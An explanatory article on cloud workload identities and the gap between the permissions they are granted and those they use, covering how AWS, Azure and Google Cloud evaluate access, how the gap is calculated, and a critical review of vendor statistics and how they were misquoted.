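# Measured gaps between granted and used cloud permissions for workload identities

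## Cloud accounts for software and the permissions they hold

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft (whose cloud is called Azure) and Google rent out computers, storage and databases, which customers operate by sending requests over a network. Both people and programs send these requests. A program needs an account so that the provider can identify the sender and decide whether to carry out the request. This account is called a workload identity. Microsoft defines the term as an identity that a customer assigns to a software workload, such as an application, script or container, but acknowledges that the industry uses the terminology inconsistently. Each workload identity holds permissions. A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on a cloud resource, such as deleting a storage bucket (a named store of files). Security companies and cloud providers have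 compared these permissions with logs of the accounts' activity, and they report that the accounts use only a small part of the permissions they hold.

A program that copies a shop's sales records from a storage bucket to a database every night needs to read files in one bucket and write rows to one database. It may also need less obvious permissions, such as permission to list the files in the bucket or decrypt them. It doesn't need to delete the bucket, start new machines or change anyone's access.

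### How a program gets an identity

On AWS, the nightly program would normally run under a role, which resembles a user account but belongs to no particular person and has no password or permanent key. Whoever or whatever assumes the role gets temporary credentials, according to AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM stands for identity and access management). AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* describes the procedure for a program on a virtual machine rented from EC2, Amazon's service for such machines. The developer creates a role, states which accounts or services may assume it, specifies the actions and resources it covers, and attaches it to the machine. The program then fetches temporary credentials from inside the machine and signs its requests with them. Each machine can have only one role, but many machines can share a role.

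Azure has an extra layer, the application object, which serves as a template for a piece of software wherever it is used. In each organization that uses the software, a service principal represents it and holds its access. The simplest choice for the nightly program is a managed identity, a type of service principal whose credentials Azure manages. Microsoft's *Explore managed identities* describes two types. Azure ties a system-assigned identity to a single machine or service and removes it when the customer deletes that machine or service. A user-assigned identity is a separate resource, so it can outlast the software it was made for.

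Google Cloud calls its version a service account and identifies each one by an email address. The developer attaches the account to a virtual machine, and programs on that machine act as the account. Here too, one account can serve many machines, and Google Cloud notes that removing a role from the account takes the permissions away from all of them at once.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools while it runs. In a cloud, an agent works under either a workload identity or a person's identity. The security company Semperis describes a type of service principal that Microsoft provides specifically for agents.

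### How the provider checks a request

A new role on AWS has no permissions until the developer attaches a policy, a structured document that names actions, the resources they apply to, and whether to allow or deny them. If the sales records are in S3, Amazon's storage service, and the database is Amazon's DynamoDB, a narrow policy for the nightly program would allow `s3:GetObject` on the sales bucket, `dynamodb:PutItem` on one table, and little else.

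An AWS role is an identity, whereas a role on Azure or Google Cloud is a bundle of permissions that a customer grants to an identity. Google Cloud names each permission by service, resource and verb, so `compute.instances.stop` is the right to stop a virtual machine. The customer also chooses where the role applies, which Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* calls its scope. A role applies to everything inside its scope, so if the developer grants the right to read stored files on a whole Google Cloud project, the nightly program can read the sales bucket and every other bucket in the project.

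Each time the program tries to read a file, the provider decides whether to allow it. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request to AWS includes the action, the resource, the identity making the request, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. AWS authenticates the identity and then collects every policy that applies. It refuses the request by default and allows it only if at least one policy statement allows the action and none explicitly denies it.

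Some policies only set ceilings. A company can impose one on all its accounts (a service control policy) or on a single role (a permissions boundary). A ceiling grants nothing, yet the request fails unless every ceiling allows it. So nobody can read off what the nightly program can do from its own policy alone. Its effective permissions are everything it can do once all its policies, inherited roles and restrictions are combined. For an AWS role, the calculation is roughly this:

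effective permissions = (what the role's policies allow ∩ what every ceiling allows) − what any policy explicitly denies

The symbol ∩ denotes the permissions found on both sides. If the developer gives the program full control of S3 but the company forbids deleting buckets everywhere, the role's effective permissions exclude bucket deletion even though its policy includes it. The formula leaves out policies attached to the resource itself. AWS (2025) notes that for most resources within one account, a grant in such a policy is enough without a matching grant in the role's own policies.

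To use an Azure resource, the program obtains a token and attaches it to its request. Azure collects the role assignments that apply to the resource, stops if it finds one that denies access, and otherwise looks for the requested action in the roles that the identity holds there. Some roles list broad actions with exceptions, which Azure subtracts before deciding. Azure adds grants together, so a narrow grant does not cancel a wide one. If the nightly program already holds Contributor, a role for creating and managing resources, across a whole subscription (a large unit of a customer's Azure resources), then giving it the Reader role on one group of resources within that subscription does not change what it can do.

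On Google Cloud, a virtual machine may have a second, older set of limits called access scopes. If the machine's storage scope is read-only, a service account with full control over stored files still cannot write them through Google's standard tools. Google now advises customers to open the scopes fully and control access through roles, partly because the scopes do not apply to every way of calling its services.

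### Keys, tokens and the audit log

The program also has to prove who it is, with either a long-lived key or a short-lived token. A long-lived key is a static credential that works until someone revokes it. On AWS it consists of an access key and a matching secret. On Google Cloud it is a private key. The program uses it to sign a statement, which it exchanges for an access token. A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours, and the program then fetches another. Roles on AWS, managed identities on Azure and attached service accounts on Google Cloud all supply such temporary credentials.

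Someone has to put a long-lived key on every machine, including those the provider starts automatically when demand rises, and replace it everywhere when it changes. If the developer of the nightly program pastes a key into a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can generally use the key from elsewhere until the owner notices. A stolen token soon stops working, but until then it normally carries all the permissions of the identity behind it, and an intruder who controls the machine can keep fetching new ones.

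The provider's audit log, called CloudTrail on AWS, records requests, including the identity that made the request, the action it attempted, the resource and the time. After a normal night, it would show the program's role reading the sales files and writing to the table, if the customer has switched on logging for reads and writes of data. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can go through these logs for a chosen range of dates and draft a policy containing the permissions the role used. Unused permissions leave no entry, so an analyst has to compare the log with the list of granted permissions to find them. The permission gap is the part of an identity's granted permissions that it did not use within a stated period.

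### The principle of least privilege

The gap matters because of the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, a mistyped command in the nightly program can wipe the sales bucket only if the program has the right to delete. They added that when a question of misuse arises, there are fewer programs to audit because fewer could have been responsible. Both reasons apply even without an outside attacker.

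AWS's practice of denying requests by default descends from another principle on their list, "fail-safe defaults", which holds that access should require explicit permission. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake in granting permissions tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains. If a system instead allows access except where it is explicitly excluded, a mistake tends to let someone in, and normal use may never reveal it.

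Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their design principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review that part of the design, not as a breach of an absolute rule. It is sensible to treat an excess permission the same way, because the principle of least privilege refers to what a job needs, and a log records only what the job has done so far.

### Why broad grants are common

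To follow the principle of least privilege, the developer of the nightly program has to know exactly which permissions the job requires. Google offers hundreds of predefined roles, and Google Cloud's *Find the right predefined roles* works through a similar case, an account that must view stored files and administer a database. A single role that covers both probably does not exist, and if it does, it may include many unrelated permissions, so Google advises looking for two. The guide also recommends roles that contain everything a user is likely to need for a given purpose, which means accepting some excess permissions as a compromise between least privilege and future requirements. A customer can write a custom role with fewer permissions, but must then update it as the job and Google's services change.

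AWS also offers ready-made policies. One of them, AmazonS3FullAccess, would quickly give the nightly program any storage permissions it lacked, but the program only reads files and doesn't need full access. AWS cautions that these policies may not provide least privilege for a particular use, because it writes them for all its customers. It can also revise a policy, and the change applies to every identity that has it. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) reports that in December 2021 AWS inadvertently added permission to read stored files to a support policy meant to cover only metadata. Even so, AWS's *How do I grant least-privilege permissions in IAM?* suggests using a ready-made policy as a temporary baseline and narrowing it later, though the program will work equally well if nobody does.

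Defaults can have the same effect without anyone choosing a policy. Google Cloud creates a default service account for its virtual machines and attaches it unless the developer specifies otherwise. Depending on the customer's settings, that account may automatically receive Editor, a role that can create and delete resources in most Google services. Google recommends turning off the automatic grant, and has made that the default for organizations created after May 3, 2024. In an older organization, a nightly program on a hastily configured machine may well be running with the Editor role, limited only by the machine's access scopes. AWS identities start with no permissions, so the problem there is habit. AWS's *SEC03-BP02 Grant least privilege access* (2022) lists giving users administrator permissions by default among the common mistakes.

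Developers who write their own policies often use wildcards, patterns that match many actions at once. `dynamodb:Get*` covers every DynamoDB action that starts with "Get", `s3:*` covers every S3 action (106, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta), and a bare `*` covers every action on every AWS service. Wildcards can also stand for resources, so a permission meant for one bucket can apply to all of them. They save time when a developer wants to deploy quickly and the documentation is unclear about which permissions a call requires.

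Excess permissions spread when programs share a policy or when developers copy one. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a task-management application whose five small functions shared a policy with six database permissions. Each function needed only one permission, yet the function that listed tasks could also delete them. When a developer copies an existing program's policy as a template for a new program, the new program gets all the old one's permissions, including any the old one never needed.

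If the nightly program lacks one right, it stops at two in the morning and the sales figures are missing at nine. The person who has to fix it is under pressure to make the error go away, and granting broad access does that on the first attempt. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, studied such repairs because administrators often grant too much access to clear a refusal. According to *Multiview*, a paper on a tool for diagnosing refused requests, an excessive grant may be noticed only after someone has exploited it. The asymmetry that Saltzer and Schroeder described, in which missing permissions are noticed sooner than excessive ones, therefore encourages the people who write policies to grant too much.

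Grants also tend to grow over time. Microsoft's *A new approach to achieve least privilege at cloud scale*, a 2021 white paper promoting a permissions-management product, observes that organizations seldom update roles and, when they do, are tempted to add permissions to an existing role instead of redesigning it. The observation is plausible despite the paper's commercial purpose. Providers also split old permissions into finer ones, so a policy that was as narrow as possible when it was written may no longer be, unless someone rewrites it. Cutting back old access is risky too. Google warns that disabling or deleting a default service account can make the applications that depend on it fail, and an administrator who inherits the nightly program may not know which other programs share its account.

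## How the gap between granted and used permissions is calculated

For one identity, the permission gap is a fraction:

gap = 1 − |U| / |G|

The gap is 1 − |U|/|G|, where |G| is the number of effective permissions the identity has and |U| is the number of those it used during the lookback window, the period of logged activity that the analyst examines. An identity that holds 200 permissions and used 10 of them in the last 90 days has a gap of 1 − 10/200, or 95%.

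*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022), a paper on generating narrower policies automatically, defines the gap as "dormant" permissions, which an identity holds but never uses. Logs can't show that a permission is never used, so in practice the definition needs a time window. Analysts also have to make several other decisions, and different choices can produce very different results from the same account and logs.

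### What counts as one permission

Suppose the developer of the nightly program gives it `s3:*` and `dynamodb:PutItem`, and the program only reads files from S3 and writes rows to DynamoDB. Expanding the wildcard gives 106 S3 actions, plus the one DynamoDB action. The program uses two of these 107 permissions, so the gap is 98.1%. If an analyst instead counts the two policy entries as written, both are in use and the gap is zero. Counting whole services also gives zero, because the program uses both S3 and DynamoDB.

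Expanding a wildcard shows more accurately what the program can do, but it also means a single character in a policy can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who expand wildcards, found an average overprivilege ratio 274 times as high in applications with wildcards as in those without.

The next decision is whether to count actions alone or pairs of an action and a resource. If the program may read files in 40 buckets but reads only one bucket, counting actions gives a gap of zero, because the program uses the one action it holds. Counting pairs gives a gap of 97.5%, because it uses one of its 40 permissions. Pairs come closer to measuring the identity's blast radius, which is everything that whoever or whatever controls the identity could read, change or destroy. However, the number of pairs grows whenever the company creates another bucket that the policy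 covers, even if nobody edits the policy.

The measured gap also depends on how many programs share an identity, because sharing can make the gap smaller while giving every program more permissions than it needs. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's task-management application, each of the five functions needs only one of six shared permissions, so the excess measured function by function is 83.3%. If all five functions ran under one role and each needed a different permission, the role's log would record the use of five of the six permissions, and the measured gap would be only 16.7%.

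### What counts as use

Lengthening the window can only add permissions to U, so for a fixed set of grants the gap shrinks or stays the same. If the nightly program also deletes old files every January, a 90-day window ending in September contains no deletions, so the right to delete counts as unused, while a 400-day window would count it as used. A role that is three weeks old has had little chance to use its permissions, and the analyst must either measure it over three weeks or leave it out.

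Logs also contain requests that the provider refused. For example, the program's own policy may let it delete buckets while a company-wide ceiling forbids this. If a faulty script attempts a deletion anyway, the formula above puts the right to delete buckets in neither G nor U, because the program never effectively had it. A tool that ignores ceilings and counts refused requests as use would put it in both sets and report the permission as used.

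Yeboah-Duako and Datta use source code instead of logs. Their tool, PrivLess, finds the calls an application makes to cloud services, looks up the permissions those calls require, and subtracts them from what the policy grants. This measures the gap between granted and *required* permissions, so a permission that a call needs counts as required even if the program has never run. The method depends on knowing which call needs which permission. The researchers had to compile a table of these from six kinds of evidence because the providers' documentation is fragmented and often incomplete. The method also leaves out access that comes from policies attached to resources.

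### Pooling permissions or averaging over identities

A study of many identities has to combine their results. For example, a hypothetical company might have five administrators, who each hold 50,000 permissions and use 500, and five narrow roles, which each hold 50 and use 40. The figure of 50,000 is realistic, since Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* put the number of permissions that customers could grant at over 40,000.

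Pooling divides the total number of permissions used by the total number granted. The ten identities together hold 250,250 permissions and use 2,700, so the pooled share used is about 1.1% and the pooled gap is about 98.9%. Averaging calculates each identity's share first, then takes the mean. The five administrators each use 1% of their permissions and the five narrow roles each use 80%, so the average is 40.5%, although none of the ten identities uses close to that share. A third statistic is the proportion of identities with at least one unused permission, which here is 100%.

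The administrators hold 99.9% of all the permissions granted in the company, so the pooled figure barely reflects the narrow roles. The pooled figure also depends on the provider's catalog. If the provider launches services that add 10,000 permissions, the administrators receive them automatically because their policies allow everything. The pooled share used then falls to about 0.9%, even though nobody's behavior has changed.

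The three statistics also respond differently when the company removes permissions. Each row below starts again from the original company.

| Change | Pooled share used | Average share used per identity | Identities with an unused permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Provider adds 10,000 permissions | 0.9% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Each narrow role loses its 10 unused permissions | 1.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
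| One administrator loses its 49,500 unused permissions | 1.3% | 50.4% | 90% |

The last two changes raise the average by nearly the same amount, although one removes 50 permissions and the other removes 49,500. A security team trying to reduce the number of identities with unused permissions would do best to start with the narrow roles, even though removing permissions from those roles improves security the least.

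Excess permissions can be unevenly distributed across applications. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, the average application held 418.75 permissions and required 1.55, but only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions.

### AWS's last-accessed data

Anyone who measures the gap from a provider's records also takes on the provider's decisions about what to record. AWS publishes what it calls last accessed information, which lists the services and many of the actions that an identity's policies allow, with the date of the latest attempt to use each. New activity appears within four hours. For whole services, the record covers at least 400 days. For individual actions, AWS began tracking on three different dates:

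- April 12, 2020, for S3
- April 7, 2021, for EC2, IAM and Lambda (AWS's service for running short functions)
- May 23, 2023, for all other services it tracks at this level

AWS started tracking later in some regions than in others. It also expanded its tracking of individual actions in steps. AWS (2023) announced in September 2023 that this tracking covered more than 140 services, and in November AWS added over 60 more. An analyst who repeated an action-level count after such an expansion could find more unused permissions only because AWS had started tracking more of them.

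The data include all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AWS refers customers to CloudTrail to check whether it allowed a particular request.

A larger limitation is that AWS gives no action-level information for "data plane" events, which are operations on the contents of a resource rather than on the resource itself. AWS's *Logging data events* includes in this category reading, writing and deleting files in an S3 bucket, and writing items to a DynamoDB table. CloudTrail does not log these events by default, and AWS charges extra for them. The nightly program does almost nothing else. AWS's data would show that it used S3 and DynamoDB, but not that it read or wrote anything in them. An analyst who calculated the gap from the tracked actions alone could therefore get 100%, even though the program uses its permissions every night.

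AWS also does not track `iam:PassRole`, the right to hand a role to an AWS service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta list it among the rights an attacker can use to acquire broader permissions, so a security team would particularly want to see its use.

The list of allowed services also differs from G, because AWS derives it only from the policies attached to the identity. The list therefore includes services that ceilings block and omits services that only policies attached to resources allow. Which error is larger depends on how the company manages access.

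If AWS tracks an action and has seen no attempt to use it, the customer sees "Not accessed in the tracking period". If an action is missing from the list, AWS may not track it. AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM* warns customers not to base decisions about permissions solely on the absence of tracking information, and tells them to check the policies themselves.

### AWS's unused-access findings

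AWS's IAM Access Analyzer produces alerts from last-accessed data and the policies attached to identities, so it has the limitations of both. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes alerts for roles with no activity, users' unused keys and passwords, and unused permissions. Access counts as unused after 90 days by default, but the customer can change this period. The tool also skips service-linked roles, which belong to AWS's own services, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

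AWS calculates effective permissions in a separate analysis of internal access, which combines identity policies, resource policies and ceilings to determine what a role can do. The analysis covers only the resources the customer selects, and it does not work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. To apply the formula strictly, a customer would have to take G from this analysis and U from the logs.

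Security Hub, which gathers security alerts across AWS, includes a version of the unused-access analysis with a fixed 90-day lookback window. A company that sets its own analyzer to 180 days may therefore see two different lists of unused permissions for the same role. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* says that the tool checks its alerts every 24 hours and closes an alert when the permission or identity becomes active. If a customer removes only some of a role's unused permissions, Security Hub closes the alert and opens a new one for the revised policy. The number of alerts can therefore stay the same while the gap shrinks, as the proportion of identities with an unused permission does in the worked example.

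### Google's role recommendations

Google's IAM recommender compares the permissions in a role with those the identity used in the last 90 days, or since the role was granted if that is more recent. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* includes a sample result for a service account with the Editor role. The account used four of the role's 5,069 permissions, to create, delete, read and list stored files, which is a gap of 99.92%. The result covers one grant of one role. An account with several roles can have several results, and because roles overlap, an analyst cannot simply add them up to get the gap for the whole account.

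The recommender uses at most 90 days of data and, by default, waits until it has the full 90 days before recommending a change. For roles granted on a project, customers can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days, but Google cautions that this may make the recommendations less accurate.

Google interprets "use" broadly. If a program checks with Google whether it holds certain permissions, Google counts all of them as used, even if the program exercises none of them. A person who edits a virtual machine in Google's web console also uses the permission to view the machine, because the console displays its existing settings.

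The recommender then uses a machine-learning model to predict which unused permissions the identity will need, based partly on which permissions other identities tend to use together and partly on which ones Google bundles into the same role. In the sample, the identity uses four permissions, and the model adds the right to view basic information about the project. Google recommends replacing Editor with a role that gives full control of stored files, a change that would remove thousands of permissions.

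A gap can remain after a customer follows a recommendation. If the customer replaces the current role with one of Google's predefined roles, the identity keeps at least a few permissions it has not used, and possibly many. Google also regularly adds and removes permissions in these roles, so the gap can change later. A custom role can match recorded use more closely.

The calculation leaves out many grants. The recommender analyzes only roles granted on projects, folders, organizations, storage buckets and datasets in BigQuery (Google's data-analysis service). It does not analyze roles that apply only under a stated condition. It also does not cover separate access-control systems, such as the one built into Kubernetes, a program for managing containers.

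### Microsoft's Permission Creep Index

All the counts above give the right to view a virtual machine the same weight as the right to delete it. Microsoft designed its Permission Creep Index to measure risk instead. The index was part of Microsoft Entra Permissions Management, a product that compared permissions with activity on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud for both people and workload identities. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* says the index compares the permissions granted with those used, and measures how much damage an identity could cause.

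The index ran from 0 to 100. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* explains that it combined the high-risk permissions an identity held but did not use, such as rights to modify or delete information, with the number of resources the identity could reach. Microsoft classed scores up to 33 as low, 34 to 67 as medium and 68 or more as high. A role that used only one of its 50 harmless viewing permissions would have a gap of 98%, but presumably a low score. Weighting permissions by the harm they allow is sensible, since that is what a security team cares about. But Microsoft's guide gives no formula for combining the two parts, so an outsider could not recalculate a score or tell whether a rise came from new permissions or new resources.

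Microsoft stopped selling the product on April 1, 2025, and scheduled its retirement for November 1. On the day sales ended, Goldstein (2025) assured customers in *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* that Defender for Cloud, a broader Microsoft security product, would keep all its existing functions for managing permissions. (CIEM, or cloud infrastructure entitlement management, is the industry term for such tools.) On December 2, 2025, Microsoft announced that it was deprecating the index and that Defender for Cloud's recommendations would stop showing it and use rules based on activity instead.

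The new rules change which identities Defender for Cloud assesses and how it decides that one is inactive. It now looks for role assignments that an identity has not used, where it previously looked at sign-ins. The lookback window has grown from 45 to 90 days, and identities created within the past 90 days no longer count as inactive. The other changes depend on the cloud:

- **Azure:** the assessment of inactive identities now takes permissions to read into account.
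- **AWS:** the assessment covers all users and roles whose permissions Microsoft can reliably evaluate, but identities that use single sign-on require CloudTrail logs. Serverless and compute identities, which belong to functions and machines, drop out of the test for inactivity.
- **Google Cloud:** the customer has to supply activity logs for any assessment to take place.

The AWS change matters most for workload identities, because it removes many of them from the count of inactive identities. Microsoft says the number of recommendations may change as a result. A company comparing its totals from before and after the change could see fewer inactive identities without having deleted any.

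Azure's default log would not be enough to reconstruct the missing figures. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure keeps this log for 90 days and does not typically record read operations. Requests to a database or for a key vault secret go into separate logs that the customer has to switch on. An analyst with only the default log would therefore count most read permissions as unused, and could look back more than 90 days only if the customer had already arranged to store the log elsewhere.

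## What share of granted permissions is used

Between 2021 and 2024, several companies published figures on how much of the access granted to cloud identities is used. Microsoft and the security company Sysdig put the share of permissions used at 1% or 2%, while other companies counted the identities that leave permissions unused. These figures describe clouds as they were in early 2024 or earlier, but companies still quote them in 2026, sometimes without the date.

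### Microsoft's reports from 2021 to 2024

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* uses data from risk assessments with more than 150 organizations worldwide. More than 90% of identities, with people and software counted together, used less than 5% of the permissions they held. Microsoft did not state the period over which it measured use.

This result shows how many identities fall below a threshold, not the average share of permissions used. If 90% of identities used just under 5% of their permissions and the other 10% used everything, the average would be about 14.5%. If nearly all identities used nothing, it would be close to zero. Both cases fit Microsoft's finding. The claim in a graphic in the same report that 95% of permissions are unused doesn't follow from this finding, because the few identities above the threshold could hold most of the permissions in the sample,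 or hardly any.

Two years later, Microsoft repeated the exercise with over 500 risk assessments and a different statistic. Its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them, and workload identities used less than 5%. Microsoft defined an inactive identity as one that had used none of its permissions in 90 days, but did not say whether the same window applied to the 1% figure.

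Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers a much larger population, the 209 million identities that the company's Permissions Management product found in its customers' clouds during 2023. Of these, 34.5 million belonged to people and 174.3 million to workloads. All identities together used 2% of their granted permissions, and workload identities used 3%. Again, the report mentions the 90-day window only in its definition of inactivity.

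Microsoft did not explain whether it pooled all permissions or averaged over identities, which can change the result substantially. Workloads made up 83.5% of the identities, so if they used 3% of their permissions on average, the average for all identities would be about 2.5% even if people used none of theirs. That is slightly higher than the published 2%. Rounding could explain the difference, and so could pooling, if people hold more permissions per identity than workloads do.

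A third reading of the 2% is the share of different permissions that any of the identities used. Microsoft wrote in its key findings that the identities held 51,000 permissions and used 2% of them. That 51,000 is roughly the number of different permissions in the three large clouds' catalogs, not the number of grants to 209 million identities. Taken literally, the sentence means that all the identities together used only about 1,020 kinds of permission. Microsoft probably meant the share of grants, as its wording later in the report suggests, but a reader cannot recalculate either share.

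Microsoft's 2024 figure of ten workload identities for every human one, the same ratio it gave in 2023, also conflicts with its own data. Across all 209 million identities, its counts give a ratio of about five to one, which matches the 83% workload share in its blog post on the findings. The ten-to-one figure may be left over from the previous report. It may also be an average of the ratios in individual organizations, which would be pulled up by small and medium-sized businesses, where there were 50 workload identities per person.

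### Whether Microsoft's figures show a trend

Microsoft's published numbers don show whether the permission gap has increased since its first report, although Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had. Given the 2021 result, the average share of granted permissions used could have been anywhere between almost zero and 14.5%, so the later figure of 1% could be a fall, a rise or no change. The sample also changed from about 150 organizations to over 500 assessments, and Microsoft did not say whether the later assessments included the original organizations.

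The increase from 1% to 2% may be much smaller than a doubling, because both figures are given as whole percentages and the underlying values could be 1.4% and 1.6%. The share for workload identities may not have changed, since Microsoft first gave an upper limit of 5% and then a value of 3%.

The 2023 and 2024 samples also contained different kinds of organizations. Microsoft offered risk assessments to companies trying out Permissions Management, so the 2023 sample probably included many prospective customers. The 2024 sample consisted of customers' clouds, and some of those customers had been using the product to remove unused permissions. Among customers who had used it since 2022, the Permission Creep Index, Microsoft's 100-point risk score, had improved by 21 points. This is the only comparison in the series that follows the same customers over time. It suggests that they reduced their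 risk, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the product contributed. The index also can't be converted into a share of permissions used.

Meanwhile, the catalog of permissions grew from over 40,000 in Microsoft's first two reports to 51,000 in the third. Microsoft put the increase at 22%, which would be correct if the earlier count was about 41,800. A larger catalog lowers the share used by identities that hold every permission, as in the earlier example of the five administrators.

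Catalog growth should therefore have lowered Microsoft's figure, but the figure rose. The customers' cleanup work could explain the rise, as could the new sample or an unannounced change in the calculation. Microsoft also reported that the proportion of inactive workload identities had halved, which would raise average use even if every active program behaved as before. The share was very low in both years for which Microsoft published one, but with so many possible causes for the rise, the figures don't show a trend.

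### Sysdig's 2%

Sysdig, which sells software that monitors cloud accounts and containers, reported in its *2024 Cloud‑Native Security and Usage Report* that people and machine identities (its term for workload identities) each used 2% of the permissions they were granted. The company analyzed thousands of customer accounts and millions of containers, but did not state how many identities it covered, over what period it measured use, or how it averaged the results.

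The match with Microsoft's 2% is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two companies were probably counting different things. Sysdig found machine identities with hundreds of thousands of unnecessary permissions that had gone unused for more than a year. If the three large clouds offered only about 51,000 different permissions between them, Sysdig must have counted some repeatedly, perhaps once for each resource or account. Still, if both ways of counting give a share of about 2%, the low result does not depend on one way of counting.

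Sysdig was more critical of excess permissions for machines than for people. Employees move between projects, and broad access saves them from asking for more each time. A program normally has a specific purpose from the start, so its creator should be able to give it a narrow, fixed set of permissions. Sysdig blamed default settings that give many tools administrative privileges on installation, which their owners rarely reduce. Some applications had received tens of thousands of permissions when a customer first set them up.

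The company also wrote that the problem was getting worse. It gave no earlier percentage to support this, and Microsoft's figure for 2023 had improved.

### Counting identities instead of permissions

Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, Volume 6* (2022) reported a result that looks even more extreme. The report covered more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts belonging to 200 organizations. Its main finding was that 99% of "cloud users, roles, services, and resources" had excessive permissions, which it defined as permissions unused for 60 days or more.

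The 99% is the share of identities with at least one unused permission, whereas Sysdig's 98% is a share of permissions. Either number can be high while the other is low. If a company has 100 identities that each hold 50 permissions and use 49, all of its identities have an unused permission, but only 2% of its permissions are unused. If another company has one idle administrator with 50,000 permissions and 99 programs that each use all five of their permissions, only 1% of its identities have an unused permission, but 99% of its permissions are unused.

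Unit 42's measure therefore easily reaches its maximum, because the nightly program from the earlier examples would count as having excessive permissions if it had just one extra database right. The 60-day window can also make the result slightly higher than a 90-day window would. As one indication of the size of the excess, Unit 42 reported that ready-made policies from cloud providers granted 2.5 times as many permissions as policies customers wrote, and that most customers preferred the ready-made ones.

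Sonrai Security, which sells a product for restricting cloud permissions, looked only at sensitive permissions, such as those that allow an identity to destroy data or change other identities' access. It found that, on average, 92% of identities with sensitive permissions did not use them over 90 days. Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024) describes the sample as 25 large enterprises with more than 10,000 cloud accounts. The measurement dates from May 2024 at the latest, although Sonrai was still using it in 2026.

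If the nightly program has full control of S3, it holds a sensitive permission, the right to delete buckets. It belongs to Sonrai's 92% as long as it never uses this or any other sensitive permission. Once it deletes a single bucket, it moves to the remaining 8%, even if it leaves many other sensitive permissions unused. Under Unit 42's definition, its permissions would be excessive both before and after the deletion. Sonrai's test is harder to fail, so 92% is in some ways the more striking result. It is also more informative about risk because it excludes harmless viewing rights.

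Of the identities that did not use their sensitive permissions, 87% were machines and 13% were people. Machines made up 81% of all identities in the sample, so most of the imbalance may reflect their greater number. Sonrai did not publish how many machines and how many people held sensitive permissions, so the two groups cannot be compared properly.

The table sets out the measurements in order of publication. "Not stated" means that the company gave no window for that particular figure.

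| Source | Sample | Lookback window | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organizations | Not stated | Identities that used less than 5% of their permissions | Over 90% |
| Unit 42, 2022 | Over 680,000 identities in 200 organizations | 60 days | Identities with unused permissions | 99% |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Not stated | Granted permissions that identities used | 1% overall, under 5% for workloads |
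| Sysdig, 2024 | Thousands of customer accounts | Not stated | Granted permissions that identities used | 2% for people, 2% for machines |
| Sonrai Security, 2024 | 25 large enterprises | 90 days | Identities with sensitive permissions that did not use them | 92% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities | Not stated | Granted permissions that identities used | 2% overall, 3% for workloads |

### How the figures changed in retelling

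Sonrai Security itself has presented its share of identities as a share of permissions, in the title of its blog post *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*. The company's data don't support that title, although the text below it states the original finding correctly. The post then applies the 92% to a typical enterprise with 11,000 identities, which gives 10,120 identities with privileges they don't use. That number would be right only if all 11,000 held sensitive permissions. If half of them did, it would be 5,060.

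In June 2026, NHI Mgmt Group, a publisher specializing in workload identities, repeated the headline version in its summary of Sonrai's post, reporting that 92% of cloud permissions had gone unused for more than 90 days. It gave the correct wording a few lines later. On a page offering assessments of AI agents, Sonrai Security states that 92% of identities hold privileged permissions they never use. This version correctly refers to identities rather than permissions, but omits that Sonrai counted only identities with sensitive permissions and observed them for only 90 days.

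Journalists also confused unused permissions with unused identities. Security Boulevard reported that 92% of the identities with sensitive permissions "were not used", but Sonrai had found only that they did not use those permissions. Many of them may have been working every day. Two articles made similar errors with Microsoft's 2023 figures. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023) correctly gave the overall share of permissions used as 1%, but then reported that less than 5% of workload identities were in use, when Microsoft meant that those identities used less than 5% of their permissions. ITPro's *Multi-cloud ‘over-permissioning’ causing cyber risk headaches for businesses* described 98% of identities with access to everything as unused, because those identities used less than 2% of their permissions.

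A security team that believed these versions might delete identities that are still in use. Deleting an identity that has done nothing for a year can be reasonable, but one that uses 3% of its permissions is doing some work, and deleting it would stop that work. The team needs to narrow that identity's policy instead, which takes longer because someone must decide which permissions to keep.

### Customers as a sample

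All four companies sold products for finding or removing unused permissions, and their samples came from customers or from organizations that had agreed to an assessment. None of them claimed to have drawn a random sample of cloud users. Microsoft's 2021 report ends with an invitation to try CloudKnox, which was later renamed Permissions Management. After giving the 92% figure, Sonrai's page presents the product that the enterprises in its sample bought to reduce it.

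It is hard to tell which way this distorts the results. Organizations that request an assessment may already suspect that their permissions are excessive, which would make the measured gap larger than the gap among cloud users in general. Sonrai's enterprises, for example, were concerned enough to buy a remedy. But existing customers may have spent months removing permissions, and companies that ignore the problem may never contact a vendor. Both would make the measured gap smaller.

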